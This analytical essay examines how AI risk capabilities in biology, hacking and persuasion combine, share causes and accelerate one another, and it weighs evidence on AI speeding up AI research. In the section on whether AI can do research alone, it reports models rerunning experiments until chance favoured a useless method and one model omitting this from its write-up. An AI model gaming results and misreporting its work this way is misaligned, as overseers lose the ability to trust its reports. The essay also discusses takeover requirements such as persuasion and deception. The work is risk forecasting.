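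Kremer's formula also allows only one try per step, and many attackers get more. A step with a 10% chance of success, tried 20 times, works at least once 88% of the time if the tries are independent. Retrying helps much less when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up something scarce. Independence between steps is also an assumption, since a single cause can make several steps succeed or fail together.

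Attackers can also hand a weak step to someone else. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models ordinary work as a sequence of steps under the smallest rule. A firm can give each step to a person, a person using AI, or AI alone, and it sometimes lets AI do a step that people do better because keeping neighbouring steps together saves more than it loses. In misuse, if a criminal can do the steps that an AI does badly, their combined capability is limited by the weakest step they can manage together, which may be well above the AI's own lowest score. An AI system working against everyone has no such partner unless it can persuade or deceive one, which is why Vermeer's team at RAND listed persuasion among its requirements for extinction.

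### When one curve stops growing

Saturation can have a large or negligible effect, depending on the rule and on which curve flattens. If the fast curve in the example stops growing after two years, at 64, the product loses that curve's growth rate and its doubling time rises from 2.4 months to 6. If the slow curve stops instead, also after two years, at 2, the product's doubling time rises only to 2.7 months.

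| Case | One curve reaches 64 | Product reaches 64³ | All three reach 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saturation | 2 years | 3.6 years | 12 years |
| Fast curve stops at 64 | 2 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Slow curve stops at 2 | 2 years | 3.8 years | never |

If a threat needs all three capabilities, a limit on the most advanced one does not reduce the threat, because that capability was never the obstacle. A limit on the least advanced one could rule the threat out, even though it would barely change the product of the three. Real curves bend gradually, which spreads these effects over time. If every curve has a ceiling, the product's ceiling is those ceilings multiplied together.

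A test that runs out of hard questions flattens a growth curve in the same way. The best systems already score about 84% on AISI's laboratory troubleshooting questions, so this score can raise a product that includes it by at most another 19%, however much the models improve. The error can be worse under a rule that takes the smallest value, because the saturated score may be mistaken for the limiting capability and hold down the whole forecast.

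### Which rule fits which threat

Adding works for dangers that arrive separately and do comparable kinds of damage. For example, a country's expected yearly loss from hacking and AI-written fraud is the sum of the average yearly losses from each. This is true even if both have the same cause, because averages add whether or not the losses are related. The chance of at least one disaster, however, is not generally the sum of the separate chances.

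One rule takes the highest category rating as the overall rating, which suits cases where a single capability is enough to create the risk. OpenAI used this rule in 2024 to rate its models before release. The *GPT-4o system card*, which describes the model's safety tests, rates GPT-4o low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion, so its overall rating was medium. The persuasion rating came from tests with political messages, in which the model's texts and chatbots beat professional human writing in three cases out of twelve. The rule makes sense for release decisions, because one unacceptable danger is reason enough to stop a release, but it is a poor measure of growth, because GPT-4o could have risen to medium in every other category without changing its overall rating.

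The smallest rule applies where an attacker needs every ability, as in Vermeer's extinction scenarios. The same rule helps an attacker when it applies to the defence. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes two ways a community's protection can differ from a simple sum of its members' contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, each member is responsible for one link and the community gets the lowest contribution. Under the best-shot rule, there is one overwhelming prize, anyone might win it, and only the best effort counts. Much of security follows the weakest-link rule, so an attacker has to break only one link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because almost all the tasks must be automated first, but may speed up the harms. His example is a bad actor who uses a system that is superhuman at software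 engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Engineers draw such structures as fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes through logic gates. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) lists the common gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and a k-of-N gate needs at least k out of N. If the danger level is 64, the three-curve example satisfies an OR gate after 2 years, a two-out-of-three gate after 4 and an AND gate after 12. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applies fault trees to AI and considers a case in which safe goals require four safety measures together. Because all four are needed, failure is an OR gate, and leaving out any one measure would make the system unsafe.

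Multiplication is the right rule when a quantity is, by definition, the product of its factors. Expected harm from cyberattacks equals the number of attackers × attacks per attacker × the chance that an attack succeeds × the damage per success. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes cyber risk models that estimate AI's effect on each of these factors. If AI raised all four by 20%, the expected harm would roughly double. Skills in biology, hacking and persuasion are not factors of a single quantity by definition, so an argument that multiplies them needs to explain why a gain in one should scale up the effect of the others.

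Many realistic threats involve more than one of these rules. An intruder can get into a company's network by exploiting a software flaw or by talking an employee into giving up a password, so hacking and persuasion are substitutes at that step. If the plan then requires laboratory skill, that skill complements both. In the example, a threat that needs the slow curve plus either of the others takes 12 years, while one that needs the medium curve plus either of the others takes 4, so no single value of σ for biology, cyber and persuasion could describe both threats.

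### Evidence for a rule

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that varies two capabilities separately, on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Suppose teams without help succeed in 10% of trials, teams with a hacking assistant in 20%, and teams with a persuasion assistant in 30%. If the effects add, teams with both should reach 40%. If they multiply, teams with both should reach 60%, and if only the better tool matters, 30%. If there is a bottleneck, one assistant would make no difference until teams also had the other. Most evaluations test one capability at a time, so they can't distinguish these cases. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of current methods, and say that testing capabilities one at a time can lead to both under- and overestimates of risk.

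Spending offers indirect evidence of how inputs combine. When one input becomes much cheaper and its share of total spending falls, the inputs are probably complements, since users run out of things to do with more of it. Jones and Tonetti point out that computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power has grown enormously. A comparable sign in crime would be hackers spending less on breaking into systems, as AI makes it cheap, and more on whatever remains scarce, such as people to move the stolen money.

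Estimates of this sort are sensitive to modelling assumptions even where the data are relatively good. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether computing power and researchers are substitutes in AI research. They looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as their relative prices changed, and got a σ of 2.58, which means strong substitutes. When they allowed for experiments near the frontier becoming more expensive as models grow, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version of the analysis is correct. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a different σ, between the tasks that make up AI research, and assumes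 that it lies between 0 and 1, which makes the tasks complements.

How easily one input can substitute for another can also change with time. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and workers are easier to substitute for each other once tasks can move between them than while the division of tasks is fixed. Attackers can also switch from a plan that needs a scarce skill to one that doesn't. A bottleneck found in an eight-week trial is therefore good evidence about people following the plan tested, but weaker evidence about what a determined group could do in several years.

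## Curves that share a cause

The same models produce the biology, cyber and persuasion scores that the combination rules treat as three separate curves. A developer trains one model on a broad collection of text, including scientific papers, computer code and political argument, and evaluators test it in each domain. More computing power or a better training method can therefore raise several scores at once. This kind of shared cause, called a common driver, makes dangerous conditions more likely to occur together. It also makes it easy to count one trend several times.

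Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for a common driver of AI capabilities in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He tracks log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and broadest stage of training, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models showed what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the figure fell below 0.8. He says this one number largely describes a stunning range of abilities, but that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level. So a forecaster can't tell from even a well-measured driver when a particular ability will arrive.

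Pretraining loss also measures only part of the driver. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Radar Digital reports his examples in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

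The relationship between loss and capability may also be changing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Measured capability has not sped up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why. OpenAI measures its loss on text from its own codebase, which may partly explain the difference.

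### One scale for many tests

If one cause drives most abilities, a single number per model should predict its scores on many different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried this with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark (a standard test) a difficulty D and a slope α:

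score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute.

The capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67). Test scores can flatten even while capability keeps growing at this rate. On a test with a slope of 2, for example, if the best model scores 50% today, its successors would score 75% after one year, 90% after two and 96% after three.

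Ho and colleagues then compared their scale with METR's time horizons. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and the fitted conversion was:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. Linear growth in these units is therefore exponential growth in the time horizon, so whether capability is "growing exponentially" depends partly on the unit used to measure it.

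The single number also predicts scores on individual tests fairly well. On average, it explains 81% of the variation across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% across those with more than 25. Some of the remaining variation comes from specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several fell short on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar summary. It tests methods that first predict the principal component of benchmark scores, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models, and then use it to predict how well AI agents will do.

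These percentages probably overstate how tightly abilities are linked, because nearly every score rises over time and any two rising series will look related. A better test would compare models released in the same month to see whether the one best at hacking was also the best at biology. Persuasion would probably be the least closely linked to the other abilities, since Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no link between compute and persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The case for a shared cause is strong for biology and hacking but weaker for persuasion.

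### Growth in compute and growth in time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if compute is the driver. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute too. After a while, the growth rate of algorithms settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then:

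growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The 1 in brackets is compute's direct effect, through larger training runs, and λ/β is its indirect effect, through algorithms. The parameter λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

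Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, which is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year. If the growth rate of compute halves, compute grows only twofold a year. A forecaster who treats algorithms as a separate trend would still expect efficiency to grow 3.5-fold, so they would expect effective compute to grow sevenfold a year, or 343-fold in three years. In the model, growth in algorithmic efficiency also slows to about 1.9-fold a year, so effective compute grows 3.7-fold a year, or 52-fold in three years.

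To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in compute. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at a similar slope, although it levelled off somewhat at the top. They call this broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive. They then applied OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date at which a model can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

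These delays depend on the assumption that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption looks weaker now that AI is speeding up AI research. But if the model is even partly right, a shortage of chips would slow biological and hacking capabilities together, so a forecast that treats their arrival dates as independent will be wrong about delays as well as advances.

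### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a catastrophe depends on three conditions, each with a 30% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and the chance that at least one holds is 65.7%. If one underlying event makes all three hold or fail together, both chances are 30%.

Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose AI progress has a one-in-three chance of being fast. Each condition has an 80% chance of holding if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it isn't, and the conditions are otherwise independent. Each condition still has a 30% chance overall.

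| Relationship between the conditions | All three hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Shared cause, as above | 17.1% | 42.6% |
| Fully dependent | 30% | 30% |

A shared cause raises the chance of a harm that needs every condition, but lowers the chance that at least one harm occurs when any single condition is enough. The average number of conditions that hold is 0.9 in every row, because dependence changes only how often they hold together.

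A forecaster who knows nothing about the relationship can still set limits. With three conditions whose chances are p₁, p₂ and p₃:

- The chance that all hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smallest of the three.
- The chance that at least one holds is at least the largest of the three and at most p₁ + p₂ + p₃ (or 100%, if that is lower).

If three conditions each have a 30% probability, the probability that all of them hold can range from 0% to 30%, and the probability that at least one holds can range from 30% to 90%. The 0% and 90% figures both apply when each condition rules out the others. That would be strange for abilities that come from the same model, so the realistic range usually runs from independence to full dependence.

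Dependence matters most when the individual chances are small. If three conditions each have a 90% chance, the chance of all three is 73% under independence and 90% under full dependence. At 1% each, it is one in a million under independence and one in a hundred under full dependence. The assumption of independence therefore most needs defending when an argument multiplies several small chances to reach a reassuringly tiny number.

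Multiplying the chances is always valid if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. In the shared-cause example, the first condition has a 30% chance. If it holds, progress is probably fast, so the second has a 72% chance, and if both hold, the third has a 79% chance. Multiplying these gives 17.1% again. The same approach would help with the four requirements for extinction in the RAND study. A system good enough to persuade people might well also be good at operating without them, so those two chances should rise together. There is no obvious reason for the chance that a system has the objective of causing extinction to rise with them.

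### Copulas and the extremes

For quantities that vary by degree, such as the time horizon in 2028, statisticians describe dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. They first remove the units by replacing each quantity with its percentile, so that an unusually long time horizon and an unusually large persuasive effect might both become "95th percentile". The copula then gives the chance of every combination of percentiles. A forecaster can change the copula while keeping the three separate forecasts fixed, to see how much the conclusion changes.

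Two copulas with the same overall correlation can give very different probabilities of extreme outcomes occurring together. Tail dependence is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that another is, in the limit as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter. The next table compares two standard copulas, both with a correlation setting of 0.5. The Gaussian copula comes from the bell curve, and the t copula (here with 4 degrees of freedom) comes from a similar curve with fatter tails.

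| Copula | If one is in its top 1%, chance the other is too | If one is in its top 0.1%, chance the other is too |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian | 13% | 5% |
| t | 29% | 26% |

Under the Gaussian copula, the chance that one measure is extreme when the other is falls towards zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises, while under the t copula it levels off at about 25%. Arguments about catastrophe are mostly about extremes, where the choice between these copulas can change a joint probability fivefold or more. Data on ordinary progress can't show which copula is right, and even Ho and colleagues' 179 models include only about two in the top 1% on any measure. Tail dependence is plausible, though, because a sudden advance in general training methods would make the forecasts for both biology and hacking too low at the same time.

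### Counting one trend three times

A shared cause can also lead to double counting, because multiplying three copies of one curve triples its growth rate. Suppose one underlying ability doubles every six months and three tests each track it perfectly. After two years, the ability has grown 16-fold and the product of the three scores has grown 4,096-fold, even though the two extra tests add no information.

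However, multiplying factors can be correct even when they share a cause. A growing cube's length, width and height all increase for the same reason, and its volume grows three times as fast as its sides. Multiplying the cube's length in inches by its length in feet and its length in centimetres would give the same growth rate, but the product would not measure its volume. A forecaster can tell these cases apart by asking whether one factor could change while the others stayed fixed, and whether the harm would then change in proportion.

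The factors in expected cyber losses pass this test, because doubling the number of attackers doubles the losses even if their skill stays the same. The product would still be correct even if AI raised every factor at once. Multiplying a general capability index by a cyber time horizon fails the test, because the time horizon largely measures the same thing as the index on a different scale.

People can also double-count evidence without multiplying anything. Three rising curves look like three reasons to expect growth to continue, but if they share a driver they may amount to little more than one. For n equally reliable measures whose errors have a correlation of r with each other:

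equivalent number of independent measures = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three measures with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair are equivalent to about 1.15 independent measures. This weakens Coxon's appeal to progress "in each of these domains", because the progress is real but much of it may be the same progress measured more than once.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is probably the best-measured case in AI of two growth curves multiplied together. The curves multiply by definition, because if a new algorithm needs a third of the compute to reach the same result, each unit of compute does as much as three did before. In the Forethought essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put the growth of training compute at about 4.5-fold a year and the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about threefold. On these estimates, effective compute grows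 more than tenfold a year (4.5 × 3 = 13.5).

Epoch AI has since used its capability scale to estimate that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Multiplied by 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, that would give 27-fold growth a year. Algorithms' share of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would rise from 42% to 54%.

The simple product assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this isn't true of the most important algorithms. They compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, it would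 have needed about 77 times as much at the largest scales of 2017.

Some algorithmic progress is a by-product of growth in compute, because some algorithms' advantages grow with scale. Suppose an algorithm's advantage over its predecessor doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. A developer who makes a training run ten times larger will then measure a 20-fold rise in effective compute relative to the old algorithm, and may credit a factor of two to better algorithms even though the algorithm has not changed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they can account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, two changes whose benefits depend on scale. Their experiments used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the figures for large models rest on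 long extrapolations.

They also found that individual improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but making all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

Other factors are closer to independent, so their gains can be multiplied with more confidence. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain, and neither depended much on the other. If that independence holds for efficiency as well as test scores, the combined gain is about 44-fold. But Patel and Han think the main benefit of better model designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which experiments at one small scale can't show.

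*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative to the simple product, in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally until there is too little training compute to use them. Further improvements then add nothing until compute catches up. In that case, multiplication works well while both curves rise but fails when compute stalls. Whitfill and colleagues' model would predict the same, though for a different reason.

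The latest evidence from inside a company suggests that algorithms can account for more of the growth than this. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. This doesn't refute Gundlach and colleagues, who studied progress up to 2023 and mostly left out reinforcement learning. But it means forecasters cannot work out effective compute from training compute alone, because they also need to estimate algorithmic progress, which is the larger factor and the hardest for outsiders to see.

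Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments even when the final training run is modest. Research compute and training compute therefore follow separate curves, and a company can expand its research compute while the training compute of each released model barely grows. How much progress is credited to compute and how much to algorithms also depends partly on accounting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of engineers who work hard to keep ever larger groups of chips busy. From outside, their work looks entirely like growth in compute rather than better algorithms.

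The same difficulty arises when analysts divide credit among the causes of faster research. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, cuts that figure to less than half. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, so productivity and compute rise together and AI can get credit for gains that came from compute.

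A joint projection that includes effective compute also has to separate causes from effects. Effective compute is an input, and scores in biology and hacking are among its results. Multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithms, and then by growth in cyber capability, counts the first two twice, because growth in cyber capability already reflects them.

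## Capabilities that speed each other up and harms that make each other worse

Several capabilities can grow together because of a shared cause, without affecting each other. Some writers also argue that the dangers interact. They may mean coupling, where the level of one capability changes how fast another grows, or they may mean that the damage from one harm weakens the defence against the next. Suppose cases of a disease double every four days, and a cyberattack on hospital records delays the response by 12 days. When the response begins, the outbreak will be eight times larger than it would have been without the delay, although nobody has become better at biology or hacking. Growth curves could in principle reveal coupling, but they don't show how well a hospital copes without its computers.

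### The mathematics of coupling

In the simplest case, the influence runs one way. Say that a driver, such as the ability to do AI research, grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, so it doubles every 1.39 years. A second capability grows at only 0.1 a year by itself, but it also gets help in proportion to the driver's level:

rate of increase of the slow capability = 0.1 × its own level + 0.04 × the driver's level

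If both capabilities start at 1, the slow one's growth rate is 0.14 at first, 0.28 after five years and 0.44 after ten. The rate approaches the driver's rate of 0.5 but never exceeds it. After ten years the slow capability is at 17, compared with 2.7 without the driver's effect.

A slowly improving capability has much less effect on a quickly improving one. It raises the faster capability's level but not its long-run growth rate. In this model, persuasion, which improves slowly, could not speed up hacking for long.

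If the influence runs both ways, growth is faster but still exponential. Take two capabilities, A and B, that would each grow at 0.5 a year alone:

rate of increase of A = 0.5 × A + 0.2 × B

rate of increase of B = 0.5 × B + 0.2 × A

Starting from equal levels, both grow at 0.7 a year and double every 0.99 years instead of every 1.39. For any pair of this kind:

long-run growth rate = average of the two separate rates + √(d² + c₁ × c₂)

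Here d is half the difference between the separate rates, and c₁ and c₂ are the cross-effects (both 0.2 in the example). Only the product of the cross-effects appears in the formula, so a strong effect in one direction adds little to the growth rate if the effect in the other direction is weak. If B's effect on A stays at 0.2 but A's effect on B is only 0.002, the growth rate is 0.52.

Steady two-way coupling produces the same straight line on a logarithmic chart as uncoupled growth at a rate of 0.7, so a straight trend can't rule coupling out. Coupling bends the line only when the coupling starts or gets stronger.

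The dramatic case arises when each capability multiplies the other's growth rate, instead of adding a fixed amount per unit. If the two stay equal, each then grows in proportion to the square of its level:

rate of increase = 0.5 × level²

The level starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year, 4 after 1.5 years, and 8 after 1.75 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years.

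| Years | No coupling | Two-way linear coupling | Growth with the square of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.1 | infinite |

After one year the two coupled curves are almost equal, so a forecaster with a year of data could easily pick the wrong one. No real quantity can become infinite, so the squared rule has to fail before two years have passed, as it did in early models of human population. Chips, electricity or time for experiments would run short. The equation doesn't determine whether the rule fails at a level of 5 or of 5,000.

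Diminishing returns decide which case AI research resembles. Suppose, in Whitfill and colleagues' model, that AI systems did all the research, their effort grew in proportion to the quality of their algorithms, and a shortage of chips did not hold them back. Then:

growth rate of algorithms = constant × (level of algorithms)^(λ − β)

If λ (how much research effort helps) is smaller than β (how quickly ideas become harder to find), progress slows down. If they are equal, progress stays exponential, and if λ is larger, the equation reaches infinity in finite time. With a starting growth rate of 0.5 a year, this takes two years if λ exceeds β by 1, as in the table, and 20 years if it exceeds β by 0.1.

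### Evidence of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether growth has sped up on four measures: a general capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics scores and a coding test called WeirdML. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted the next six months. One was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, as the squared rule does.

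Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines described the trend best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact form of the trend remains uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

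A better training method would produce a change of slope with or without coupling. The timing also counts against coupling as the main cause of this change. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on its index and October 2024 on METR's time horizons. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged before February 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. AI help with research could therefore explain a recent acceleration much better than one in 2024. The same doubt applies to the fall in AISI's cyber doubling time from 8 months to 4.7.

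METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the cause of the acceleration as well as its size. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

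On Ho and colleagues' conversion, doubling the slope of such an index would raise yearly growth in the time horizon from 7.6-fold to 58-fold.

The estimate depends on which models it includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later growth look steeper. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gives reasons its figure could be too low, including the continuing automation of research.

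METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It is much less sure of its guess that AI caused about 80% of it, and Tadepalli puts the share below half. The larger AI's share, the stronger the coupling. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI raises it by two-thirds. If AI supplied half, the rate without AI would have been 1.5 times the old one, and AI raises it by only a third.

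Both numbers are far below what Anthropic's staff report. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI multiplied their output by about four. By the second quarter, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even if both figures are roughly right, they could still fit METR's estimate, because the steps that AI speeds up least limit the pace of research. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

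Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

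METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that unseen bottlenecks could prevent it. METR's measurements are not enough to support that extrapolation. Its two growth rates, one before October 2025 and one after, show that the pace rose, but not whether it will settle at the new level, as it would if AI remained a helpful assistant, or keep rising as each model improves the next. A third estimate made in the same way would help more than refining the first two.

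Faster research also does not by itself make a disaster likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

### Can AI do the research alone?

To close the loop, AI would have to do the parts of research that people still do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and had no internet access.

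Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods it knew. Its method also slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better, and Sol left this out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but still did not fully solve the task. A single research problem gives a poor estimate of the average. But the false claims of success matter for coupling, because people have to check the work and their time then limits progress.

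*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from a Princeton-based team. The team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two attempts and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. Both attempts ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The reviewers may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

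Agents do better on smaller tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that fails at whole projects can still save much of the time spent on parts of them. The models in Epoch AI's main test were also older than the ones METR's data covered, and the gap is closing quickly on the tasks that OpenAI tracks. The evidence supports the view that AI capability and AI research partly speed each other up, with people still involved.

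Faster AI research should improve AI's hacking ability before its abilities in biology or persuasion. Hacking is easy to train for because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can also check the results. Checking a laboratory result takes days or weeks, and checking whether an opinion has changed requires a person, so applying METR's factor of two to biology or persuasion would require separate evidence.

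### Phishing, where persuasion meets hacking

Phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to make someone reveal a password or install malicious software, is the most obvious link between persuasion and hacking. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, cites several studies for the claim that language models can already assist phishing campaigns. Bales also notes that AI may help to detect phishing emails, but gives no figure for either effect.

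A controlled study of phishing can compare how many people click on links in AI-written and human-written emails. This would measure uplift at one step of an attack but not coupling, because a more convincing email doesn't make a model's other hacking skills improve sooner.

How much that uplift helps also depends on how many targets the attacker has. With a single target, doubling the click rate doubles the attacker's chances. With 20 independent targets, a click rate of one in ten gives the attacker an 88% chance of at least one click, and doubling the rate raises that only to 99%. Better persuasion therefore helps most against a few well-chosen people and less when the attacker can send bulk email.

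### Harms that weaken defences

Bales describes a polycrisis in which AI causes several interacting harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of weapons. Together, these do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone. They then cause or amount to a catastrophe, which for Bales means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

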